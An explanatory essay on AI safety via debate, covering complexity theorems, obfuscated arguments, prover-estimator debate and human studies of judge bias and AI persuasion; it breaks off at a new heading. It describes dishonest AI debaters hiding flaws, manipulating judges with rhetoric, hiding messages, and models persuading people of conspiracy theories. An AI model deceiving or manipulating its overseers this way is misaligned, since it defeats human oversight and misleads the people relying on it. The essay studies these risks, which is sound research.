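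Kovařík and Carey's other favourable case concerns a judge who can take in only a little at a time. Each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, much as someone might learn which city a person lives in before learning the street. Suppose that the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. If L is the most by which the answer can vary, the winning answer is then within

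L / 2^⌊√N⌋

of the truth, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With 25 turns each, the error is at most 1/32 of L, and with 100 turns it is about a thousandth.

Feature debates leave out claims that cover many cases at once, which kept the prime-counting debate short. If each argument could only reveal whether one number is prime, a debater might need a turn for every number up to 16, and doubling the range would double the number of turns. Alice's claim that there are three primes between 9 and 16 covers eight numbers and commits her to something Bob can attack. With claims like this, doubling the range adds only one round. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to debate's success. Their general model allows them, but their results about feature debates don't cover them.

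### What the proofs take for granted

All of these results assume that the debaters play optimally and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes, which is hard for a person to do. The 2018 theorem lets us *choose* a suitable judge for each problem in PSPACE, but it doesn't show that a doctor or a civil servant is a suitable judge for the problem in front of them.

The debate must also end with something the judge can check, and the checks together must lead to the right answer. The second condition can fail even if the judge can check every step. Suppose the debaters are predicting a random process, such as the weather. Alice could choose the random events so that each step is plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Bob can challenge any step, but the judge will find nothing wrong with it. Fixing the random events in advance restores the theorem, though Irving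 and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to debate that way.

Finally, the theorems are about answers and don't show what Alice cares about. Alice reports six primes because seven would lose, and the proof would also hold if Alice cared only about winning. Even arguments for a true answer can serve another purpose, as Holland and colleagues showed with their tilted probabilities.

### Play that is nearly optimal

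Real debaters will at best come close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would still try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed an argument, but admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument". They expect a lot to depend on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much credit a debater gets for a better argument compared with finding a flaw. A losing debater may also take risks such as lying, much as a losing Go player may start a large fight.

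The prime-counting debate shows how a small error rate can add up. Suppose Bob picks the half with the lie 99% of the time. If he picks the wrong half even once, Alice can win by telling the truth for the rest of the debate. For numbers up to 16, Bob needs to be right four times in a row, so he catches Alice about 96% of the time. For numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, he needs to be right 200 times in a row, so he catches her only about 13% of the time.

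Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove a guarantee for nearly optimal play under different rules, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. If both come close enough to the best score available to them, the answers are correct on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions. "Close enough" means within

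ε / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of times the debaters break a claim down, and ρ measures how easily errors in the parts can overturn the whole. For 95% correct answers, with ρ = 4 and three levels, they must come within about 0.00004 of the best score. With ten levels, it is about 0.000000002, although a single round can be worth as much as one point. The theorem also requires suitable ways of breaking down nearly all of the questions. It does answer Irving and colleagues' doubt in principle, but I would not expect ordinary training to meet such a tolerance in deep debates.

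### Is honesty the only equilibrium?

Even perfect play may not determine what the debaters do, because a game can have several equilibria. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski considers this problem when the judge can be fooled. He defines a *defeater* as an explanation of why a proposal or argument is bad, and assumes that every bad argument has one. This includes bad defeaters, so a misleading objection always has a good reply.

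In Demski's version of debate, the judge scores each statement in turn. A debater gains 1 point for appearing to defeat the previous argument, and its opponent loses 2. Either side can concede. Suppose one AI recommends spending $100 on a kitten, and the other objects that the owner may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. If the judge finds this decisive, the second AI gains 1 and the first loses 2. The first can then reply that a friend would take the kitten, and if this convinces the judge, the first gains 1 and the second loses 2.

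Suppose the opponent is honest and will expose any lie, unless the debate ends first, which happens with probability p after each turn. A convincing lie then earns an average of

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

points, which is negative if p is below one half. Conceding earns nothing, so conceding is better than lying. If a defeated debater lost only 1 point, the average would be p, and lying would always pay. This is why Demski's game isn't zero-sum.

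Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but perhaps not the only one. Every argument, even a true one, may have a false objection that fools the judge for a while. If so, a debater facing unknown opponents has no reason to think the truth is safer to defend than a lie. Demski compares the result to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can keep gaining a little by making the other lose more. He roughly estimates that training would push debaters towards honesty only if lying were more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

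Demski later conceded part of this argument after discussing it with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, changing the scores won't help much, because the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Shah thought it was necessary to assume that such replies eventually run out. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that they are harder to find during training, but agreed that he had given little reason to abandon zero-sum scoring.

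His objection to the PSPACE result doesn't depend on the scoring. In the prime-counting debate, the judge accepts that there are four primes up to 8 only because Bob hasn't challenged it. That makes sense only if at least one debater is honest. A judge who assessed every claim on its merits would have to verify the opening answer directly, and could then settle only NP questions. The other rounds would help keep the judge from being fooled, but they wouldn't let the judge settle any more questions.

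In a zero-sum game between two players, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected score. This makes multiple equilibria less worrying, but they can still lead to different answers, as in the argument about the switches. With more than two debaters, the expected score can also differ between equilibria. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies debaters that take turns announcing one of two answers, each having heard the earlier announcements. If they disagree, they present evidence, and the answer with more supporters wins. A tie goes to the answer that is slightly easier to argue for. The judge then picks one of the winning answer's supporters at random, and each debater mainly wants to be picked.

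Three debaters can all choose to lie even when the truth is easier to defend. Suppose the truth is slightly easier to argue for, but the debaters would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. With two debaters, both tell the truth, because a liar would lose to an honest opponent. With three, if the first told the truth, the second could lie and the third would then break the tie in favour of the lie. The first therefore does better to lie from the start, and the other two join in, so there is no debate. The judge in this model only weighs the amount of evidence and never checks a decisive fact, so it is much weaker than H.

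A stronger guarantee would make honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does, so neither debater would have to guess which equilibrium the other is playing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves this for claims that Alice can break into parts, as long as the whole doesn't depend too heavily on any few of them. Alice can always win with a true answer. If the answer is false, Bob can catch the lie with high probability, without knowing which part is false, by choosing parts at random and repeating the debate enough times.

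## Can a rival expose a false argument that is too long to check?

Choosing parts at random works well if many of the parts are false. But if a single false step invalidates an argument of a million steps, Bob could repeat the debate for years without picking it, so he needs to know where it is. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles.

### People debating physics

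*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts. The researchers hoped to use the same rules to train AI systems. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer while the other defended a worse one by whatever means worked, and a judge had to pick the right answer.

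They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the cube melts. It stays the same. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on each debate. They set this high target because honesty should have a systematic advantage if the theory is right, so a slight improvement over guessing would not have reassured them.

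The early debates did not work well enough, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a new question. Some dishonest arguments split up the problem in a misleading way, so that every claim was true within the wrong framework.

Barnes and colleagues responded by narrowing the debates. When one debater objects to part of the other's argument and the other disputes the objection, they hold a new round about that objection alone. This can happen several times, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue.

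The narrower rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem. With only 250 characters for an argument, a debater could make a claim about the volume of "the ice" and decide later whether that included the bubble. The team addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't pick the meaning of "the ice" that helps its side later. A liar must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater specific claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge. Developers can copy an AI system exactly, but the team had to approximate this with human debaters, for example by using teams of two.

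Cross-examination also helps in theory, extending debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that is probably larger and includes questions whose shortest proofs are exponentially long. Alice could never state such a proof, but separate copies of her can answer questions about any line of it. If no consistent proof supports their answers, Bob can find two answers that conflict.

### Knowing that there is a mistake somewhere

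Cross-examination exposes what a liar knows and is hiding, but it is much less useful against a mistake that the liar cannot find either. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, an argument stands if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win by making up a very large, slightly flawed argument, even if the honest debater was sure it contained a mistake.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no fix for it and thought it might seriously limit what debate can do.

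Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Bob can run a fast test showing that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its divisors. Nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, and some widely used encryption depends on their being hard to find.

If the number isn't prime, it has a divisor between 2 and its square root. Alice splits these candidates into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Nine of the claims are true and one is false. Bob doesn't know which one is false, so he has a one in ten chance of picking it. Alice then splits the range he picked into ten smaller ranges, and he guesses again. After three rounds, the chance that his range still contains the divisor is one in a thousand. It takes about 300 rounds to get down to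 a single number. By then Bob has almost certainly picked a range with no divisor, so Alice's claims about it are true and the judge confirms them.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could count the primes in each half to find the lie. Here he is just as capable as Alice and knows she is wrong, but he still loses. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so making the false argument takes her very little work.

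The judge can't just take Bob's word that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long argument, including a correct one. Bob could instead explain the fast test, and Alice would find no flaw in it. But the judge would then have two unrefuted arguments for opposite answers, and many disputes have no such test.

It isn't clear how often AI systems could do this. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024), one reader pointed out that the liar has to spread the likely error over many different steps, which is easy with prime factors but may often be difficult, perhaps in ways people could learn to recognise. The reply was that weak versions are common, for instance when Alice offers the best answer she has found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually win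 those by spending more effort than Alice. Prime factors are a harder case because someone searching for a divisor learns very little about it before finding it.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to find the published studies, discard any with clear flaws, and combine the rest. Carrying it out takes T steps, some of which call for human judgement, such as whether a particular study is flawed. The debate then works as follows:

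1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down all T steps, predicting what a person would say wherever the plan calls for a judgement.
2. Bob reads the steps and points to one that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgement. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one step of her argument must be wrong on its own, and Bob can find it by going through the steps in order. If solving the problem takes T steps of computing, the honest debater needs at most on the order of T log T, which is only slightly more. The dishonest debater can have unlimited computing power and still lose. This is a big improvement on the 2018 theorem, where the honest debater might need exponentially more time than any real system has. The method is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge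 need little computation.

People don't always agree, so the paper also covers judgements that are partly random. Alice might write that 80% of experts would call a study flawed. She and Bob then jointly generate a random number to decide which answer the next step uses, so that Alice can't choose a series of unlikely events, as she could in the weather example. If Bob challenges the 80% figure, the judge tests it by asking several people.

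Asking a handful of people can't distinguish a probability of 80% from one of 79%, so errors of that size must have little effect on the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the plan satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ, for some fixed number K. The judge then has to measure the disputed probability to within about 1/K, which requires asking on the order of K² people.

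K can be large. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out "yes". If each judgement is certain to be "yes", the answer is too. If each has a 99.9% chance of being "yes", the answer has only about a 37% chance. Lowering each judgement's chance by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers the answer's chance by about 63 points, so K is at least 630, and the judge might have to ask hundreds of thousands of people about one step. An average of 1,000 judgements is far less sensitive to small errors in each.

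The larger problem is how much Alice has to write. An AI may have learned shortcuts from its training data that solve a problem in 1,000 steps, none of which a person could judge. If each step takes another 1,000 to spell out, Alice has to write a million. Spelling out only the one step Bob picks would cut the total to 2,000, but it would also bring back obfuscated arguments. Alice could fill the 1,000-step version with results that neither debater can work out, such as whether a range contains a divisor.

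Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. He multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a divisor in a certain range. If she says that it doesn't, he reveals the divisor, which shows that she can't answer such questions. Bob therefore has to create problems that look just like the disputed ones but whose answers he secretly knows, and for some problems that is as hard as solving them. Alice could also admit that she can't answer the test question and still insist on her original claims, and Brown-Cohen and Irving had no rigorous way to count that against her.

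### How little the judge has to read

In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters do nearly all of the work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge reads about 23 bits of a million-step argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge could hardly read less. If an answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, no debate can settle it with a judge who reads fewer than 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read could save about three more bits, if the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time.

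Most of what the judge reads is the location of the faulty step, which Bob has to supply. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find that location. It is an open question whether the judge's work stays this small with realistic debaters. In the prime number example, the judge could easily check the false claim, but Bob cannot say where it is.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

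In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require Bob to find the mistake. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the claim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely each answer is. Alice receives a small opening reward, which is on average proportional to the probability that Bob gave her answer.
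2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. For example, he can say that exactly one of them is false.
4. The rules work out how likely the claim would be if Bob's new probabilities were correct, and compare this with his earlier estimate. If the two differ, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
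5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim as the claim.
6. At the bottom, Alice again says which way Bob is wrong, and a person judges the last subclaim. She gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's estimate.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so a debater caught late loses more than it could have gained earlier.

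Suppose a claim is true only if 100 simple statements are all true. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Alice says the claim is true and arranges the statements in ten groups of ten. Bob assigns a probability of 0% to the claim, 90% to each group, and 99% to each statement. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing on average from comparing them. She can also pick a statement, say that 99% is too low, and have a person check it. The statement is true 99 times out of 100, and she gains 0.01 each time. The other time she loses 0.99, so her average gain is zero.

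If ρ is 4, the opening reward in a debate of this depth is at most 1/64, or about 0.016. Alice would have earned that reward by admitting the claim was false, so lying leaves her worse off, and Bob has beaten an obfuscated argument without finding the mistake in it.

### Why some true arguments lose

Bob can use the same numbers against a true claim. Suppose all 100 facts are true, and he pretends that one of them is false.

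| | One fact is false, and nobody knows which | All the facts are true, and Bob is pretending |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's estimate for the claim | 0% | 0% |
| Bob's estimate for each group | 90% | 90% |
| Bob's estimate for each fact | 99% | 99% |
| How often the fact that Alice picks is true | 99% of the time | Always |
| Alice's average score for defending the claim | 0 | 0.01 |

The verdicts are the same in 99 of 100 debates. Alice gains 0.01 by defending the truth, but Bob would have conceded the full 0.016 if he had been honest, so he does better by pretending.

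To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true isn't stable with ρ = 4, because its chance of being wrong can reach 10ε. They contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to bring support down to half, so the claim is stable with ρ = 4.

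Setting ρ to 10 would make the argument about the 100 facts stable, but it would shrink the opening reward to 0.001, a very weak training signal. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, a Bob who picks subclaims at random needs about 1,000 debates to catch one lie. In prover-estimator debate, the number is on the order of ρ³, or 64 if ρ is 4, so the method is practical when arguments are stable enough to allow a small ρ.

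Without stability, honest answers can lose, but Bob can still beat false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say they need stability for usefulness, not safety. Buhl and colleagues make the same point in their safety case, arguing that where stability fails, the debate gives no answer, which is inconvenient but doesn't mislead anyone. Debate would be much less useful, though, if stability failed for most important questions. It can fail for mathematical proofs, where one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

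Their theorem has had a troubled history. The first version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed, and a revision of July 2026 gives the corrected result. Several limits remain:

- **Averages:** the guarantee covers Alice's average score over many questions, so she can still win with a false answer to a particular one.
- **Cost:** the bound on Bob's computing grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.
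- **Finding Bob:** the proof constructs Bob with a procedure that uses the correct answers, so nobody could actually run it. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, and that he needs only moderately more computing than Alice if q is small.
- **People's mistakes:** the debate ends with a human judgement, and if people make the same mistake systematically, Alice can profit from it.
- **Hidden messages:** Alice could hide information in her subclaims, much as the debater in Holland and colleagues' model did in its tilted probabilities.

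### Could the judge manage without a rival?

Computer scientists have long known that a judge with little time can check a PSPACE computation with the help of a single untrusted prover. The judge first has to turn the computation into algebra, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so that "x and y" becomes the product xy. The judge can then test the prover's claims by setting the variables to other numbers, such as x = 5, and a false claim will almost certainly give the wrong result.

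This fails if x is a person's opinion of a study, because the person can say "yes" or "no" but has no answer corresponding to 5. Human judgement is a black box, which we can question but cannot rewrite as a formula. A result *relativises* if it still holds when everyone involved can consult a black box. Unlike the one-prover theorem, the 2018 debate theorem relativises, because Bob's choice of what to challenge replaces the algebra. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute believes results of this kind must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

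Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, quote this view and look for cases where one prover is enough anyway. They are uneasy about debate because it assumes two equally capable AIs, at least one of them truthful. An earlier impossibility result shows that no one-prover method works for every computation. If the answer depends on every judgement in a long list, the judge has to check them all.

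But many computations are less delicate. Chen and colleagues call one *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. A single AI then commits itself to a record of the judgements it used, and the judge checks some of them at random. If a false result would need more than 1% of the judgements to be wrong, 300 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one. (Chen and colleagues also handle black boxes with a simple algebraic structure, which could represent a database but probably not a person.)

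Robustness is very similar to the stability that prover-estimator debate needs to accept true arguments. So when an argument rests on plenty of independent evidence, the rival may add less than it seems to. But prover-estimator debate has the advantage that Alice spells out only one path through her argument, whereas Chen and colleagues' prover has to carry out the whole computation.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, turn a debate directly into a one-prover protocol. A single checker runs the honest Bob as a program, puts his questions to Alice and then decides as the judge would. If Bob can defeat every false claim, so can the checker. This works whenever the honest Bob runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time. However, the checker has to do all of Bob's work, which the debate had spared the judge.

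Chiesa and colleagues use this reduction to show that debate cannot always keep data private. An employer might want to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing the worker's medical records. The researchers construct a problem where a lone checker can be sure of a claim only by asking the black box about the secret itself. The checker therefore has to learn the secret, and by the reduction, Bob and the judge together must learn it too.

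An AI can keep the judgements behind its answer private if whoever supplies them signs them. For example, a doctor could digitally sign each medical opinion, and the AI could then prove that it holds signed opinions supporting its answer without revealing them. This also lets a judge check long computations quickly without an honest rival or a robust argument, but the judge has to trust the signer.

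### When an equal rival would have won

Whether an undefeated AI could have won with false claims depends on the rules of its debates.

| Rules | What it takes to defeat a false claim |
|---|---|
| Debate that narrows to one disputed part at a time | The rival can tell which part is false in every round. |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The AI has written out its whole argument in steps that people can judge. The rival has time to check them all and can predict what people would say. |
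| Prover-estimator debate | The rival gives good probabilities, which may take more computing than the AI uses. It wins on average, and true but unstable claims can lose too. |
| Random checks with no rival | A false result would need many wrong judgements. |

If debates only narrow to one part of an argument at a time, an AI can beat an exact copy of itself with a false answer, as Alice does with the 600-digit number. A perfect record against equals would then give the hospital only weak evidence that the AI is right on any question where a mistake could be hidden that well.

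Doubly-efficient debate gives the hospital much better evidence, and the rivals don't have to be as powerful as system A. If A fully wrote out its reasoning about a drug dose and was wrong, any rival able to check every step could have won. The hospital would still need to check that the rivals have this ability, perhaps by planting errors and seeing whether they find them.

In prover-estimator debate, the average score matters more than the number of wins. With ρ = 4 and the three-level debate about the 100 facts, an AI that averaged 0.015 against the Bob in the proof would have to answer at least about 96% of the questions correctly. Against a worse Bob, it could get the same score with many more false answers. No one has shown that training would produce a Bob as good as the one in the proof.

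## How far can a human audience be trusted to pick the honest side?

Even a Bob as good as the one in the proof needs a judge who rules correctly on the last subclaim. The doctors on the hospital's panel might instead have preferred A because it sounded confident or told them what they already believed.

### The original worries about judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. Psychologists use "belief bias" to mean judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable, regardless of its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

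"AI safety via debate" suggests several remedies. Developers could take a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, give more weight to people who do well on tests of judgement, or train people to judge better. Instructions may also matter, since people can score higher on science tests when asked what is known instead of what they believe. And if people judge only some topics badly, it may be enough to know which ones.

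A majority vote helps if the judges are usually right and make different mistakes. If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if the judges share a bias, adding more of them does little to correct it.

A judge may also not know the concepts being debated. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729, and Bob says the lemma is correct. They narrow the dispute to one inference, that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't switch to another step, because she has already said where the *first*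 mistake is.

Experts often rely on concepts that nobody has defined precisely, and a judge can't check those from the form of a sentence. A judge might also follow any three statements in a row but lose track of a hundred. In such cases, how the debate fails matters a lot. As Irving and colleagues put it, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

A very capable AI might manipulate the judge, using only text to persuade a person to do something dangerous. Irving and colleagues doubt that one short sentence could do this, so they would limit debaters to short statements. The AI would then need several, and its opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. Developers might also notice early successes, for example if a debater suddenly began to win whenever it spoke first, so an unbroken run of wins can be a warning sign as well as a reason to trust an AI. But noticing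 wouldn't help if the first success let the AI escape human control.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether the style of an argument can sway people who hear both sides. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the case, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal, and neither could invent facts.

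The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring:** bringing back earlier information so that the judge sticks to a first impression.
- **Verbosity:** arguing at greater length, with one additional reason.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones.
- **Jargon:** using technical or legal language that adds nothing.

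For each story, the researchers applied every style to the true side and to the false side, making two versions each time. Together with one unaltered debate per story, this made 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus if they named the real culprit.

Overall, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67% of the time when it used one of the styles and 50% of the time when its opponent did. The 8.6-point shift is about half of that gap, and is roughly what a debater gains by using one of the styles compared with a debate with no manipulation.

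| Style | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the study could not show that any style worked better than another. Only about 80 people judged debates in each style. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret because the longer argument contained an extra reason, which could reasonably change someone's mind.

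The 8.6 points come from manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one language model. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues first showed the debates to six models. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way, and otherwise rewrote it. Less carefully chosen rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But a debater in training would learn from a very large number of verdicts, and might find tricks that work much better.

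The study also did not test the main remedy from 2018. When the researchers rewrote one side, they kept the other side's words unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation. Doing so might have helped, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may simply have called the side they had rejected biased.

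Speaking order seems to have mattered more than style. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 59% of the debates even when it was wrong. Each story kept the same order throughout, so differences between the four stories may explain part of this gap. A majority vote would not make such judges reliable. If eleven independent judges are each right 41% of the time, the majority is right only about 27% of the time.

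Among the 242 participants who explained their verdict, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide, much as legal scholars have proposed checklists for courtroom judges. Nobody yet knows whether directing people to the physical evidence would make them more accurate, since those who looked for it may already have been better at solving such cases.

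### Persuading people of falsehoods

Other recent studies have measured how well an AI can mislead people when nobody argues back. This setup is closer to consultancy than to debate, but it shows how much a rival would have to correct.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and a language model then argued for or against it. In the first study, the model was a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards. On a 100-point scale, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference between the two effects was not significant. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the model was roughly as good at misleading people as at correcting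 them. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

The truth did better in other ways. Arguments against a theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of participants, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. And when a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. That is good news for debate, because the second conversation resembles a rival's reply. But rebuttal was easier here than it would be in a debate, because the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the first AI could not answer back.

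When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. The model could still mislead people somewhat by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A rival in a debate can't refute a true fact, so it would have to supply the missing context and persuade the judge that the context matters.

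The last study compared four more advanced models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and lowered belief by 14 points. A developer can therefore make a model resist instructions to mislead, but training it to win debates could weaken that resistance if misleading arguments won.

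In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions that people answered no better than by guessing, on subjects such as physics and probability. In their first experiment, participants discussed five questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each one. The fifth was one they had felt unsure about, and the model always argued against their original answer. It talked people out of a correct answer 82% of the time and out of a wrong one 76% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

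In four experiments, people learned to trust a reliable AI more than an unreliable one, but only if they found out the correct answers as they went along. Without that feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right 38%. People will often need debate for questions whose answers nobody can look up, so judges may never get that feedback.

Participants were also poor at telling error from deceit. When the AI had been wrong every time, they rated the idea that it was mistaken (5.7 out of 7) almost the same as the idea that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). A judge who spots a false answer may therefore still have little idea whether the debater is dishonest.

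The truth had a clearer advantage in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). People taking a quiz for money chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for persuading them. They gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%, so Claude's lead over them was larger when arguing for wrong answers. Some of the quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without help, which accounts for part of the gap between right and wrong answers. That may also be why Jones and colleagues, who chose questions on which people had little idea of the answer, found no such advantage for the truth.

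Optimising an AI for persuasion can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its checkable claims were inaccurate. Across the whole study, though, inaccurate claims did not make a conversation more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most persuasive AI made about 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate. That would be risky in a debate where a rival can win by refuting any one claim, provided the judge enforces that rule.

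### What to do when a debater is caught lying

It is not obvious that a judge should vote against a debater who is caught saying something misleading. Suppose A recommends the right dose of a drug but misquotes a study, while its rival recommends the wrong dose and exposes the misquotation. A doctor who votes for the better answer will still choose A. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other side has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the question.

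Abram Demski has asked whether any instruction to the judge gives debaters the right incentives. If judges vote for the answer they think is true, a debater may gain nothing by catching its opponent in a lie. Early in training, both debaters say many false things, so one lie reveals little about who is right. Late in training, if one debater chooses its answer first, judges may learn that this debater is usually right and dismiss its lies as slips.

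An alternative rule is that the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses, but this makes saying very little the safest policy. Demski imagines two AIs debating the sum of a long list of numbers before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The first AI says 92 and refuses to explain. The second says 91, the sum of 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the second half. Only the second AI has given its opponent something to attack. A judge who trusts the first AI by default will side with it, although it has offered no evidence.

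Christiano replied that judges should assume the debaters could have defended any unchallenged claim, as long as there was enough time left to challenge it. Under this rule, a debater that explains its answer beats one that doesn't, and if the explanation is false, the opponent can dispute one half of the sum. Claims made near the end deserve little confidence because nobody has time to test them.

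This requires judges to follow a procedure that may conflict with their own opinion. It also changes what a record of wins means. If the hospital's doctors punished every exposed lie, A's 450 wins would show that no rival had caught it in a lie that the doctors recognised, but not that the doctors thought its answers were the best.

### Rewarding an answer to a different question

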